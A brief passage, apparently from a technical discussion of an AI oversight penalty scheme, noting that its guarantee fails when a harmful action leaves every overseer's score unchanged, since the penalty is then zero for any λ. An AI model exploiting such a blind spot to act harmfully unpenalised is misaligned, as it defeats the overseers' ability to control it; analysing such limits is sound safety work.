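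The guarantee also assumes that every action other than the default changes at least one overseer's score. If a harmful action leaves all the scores unchanged, its penalty is zero, so no value of λ can prevent it.
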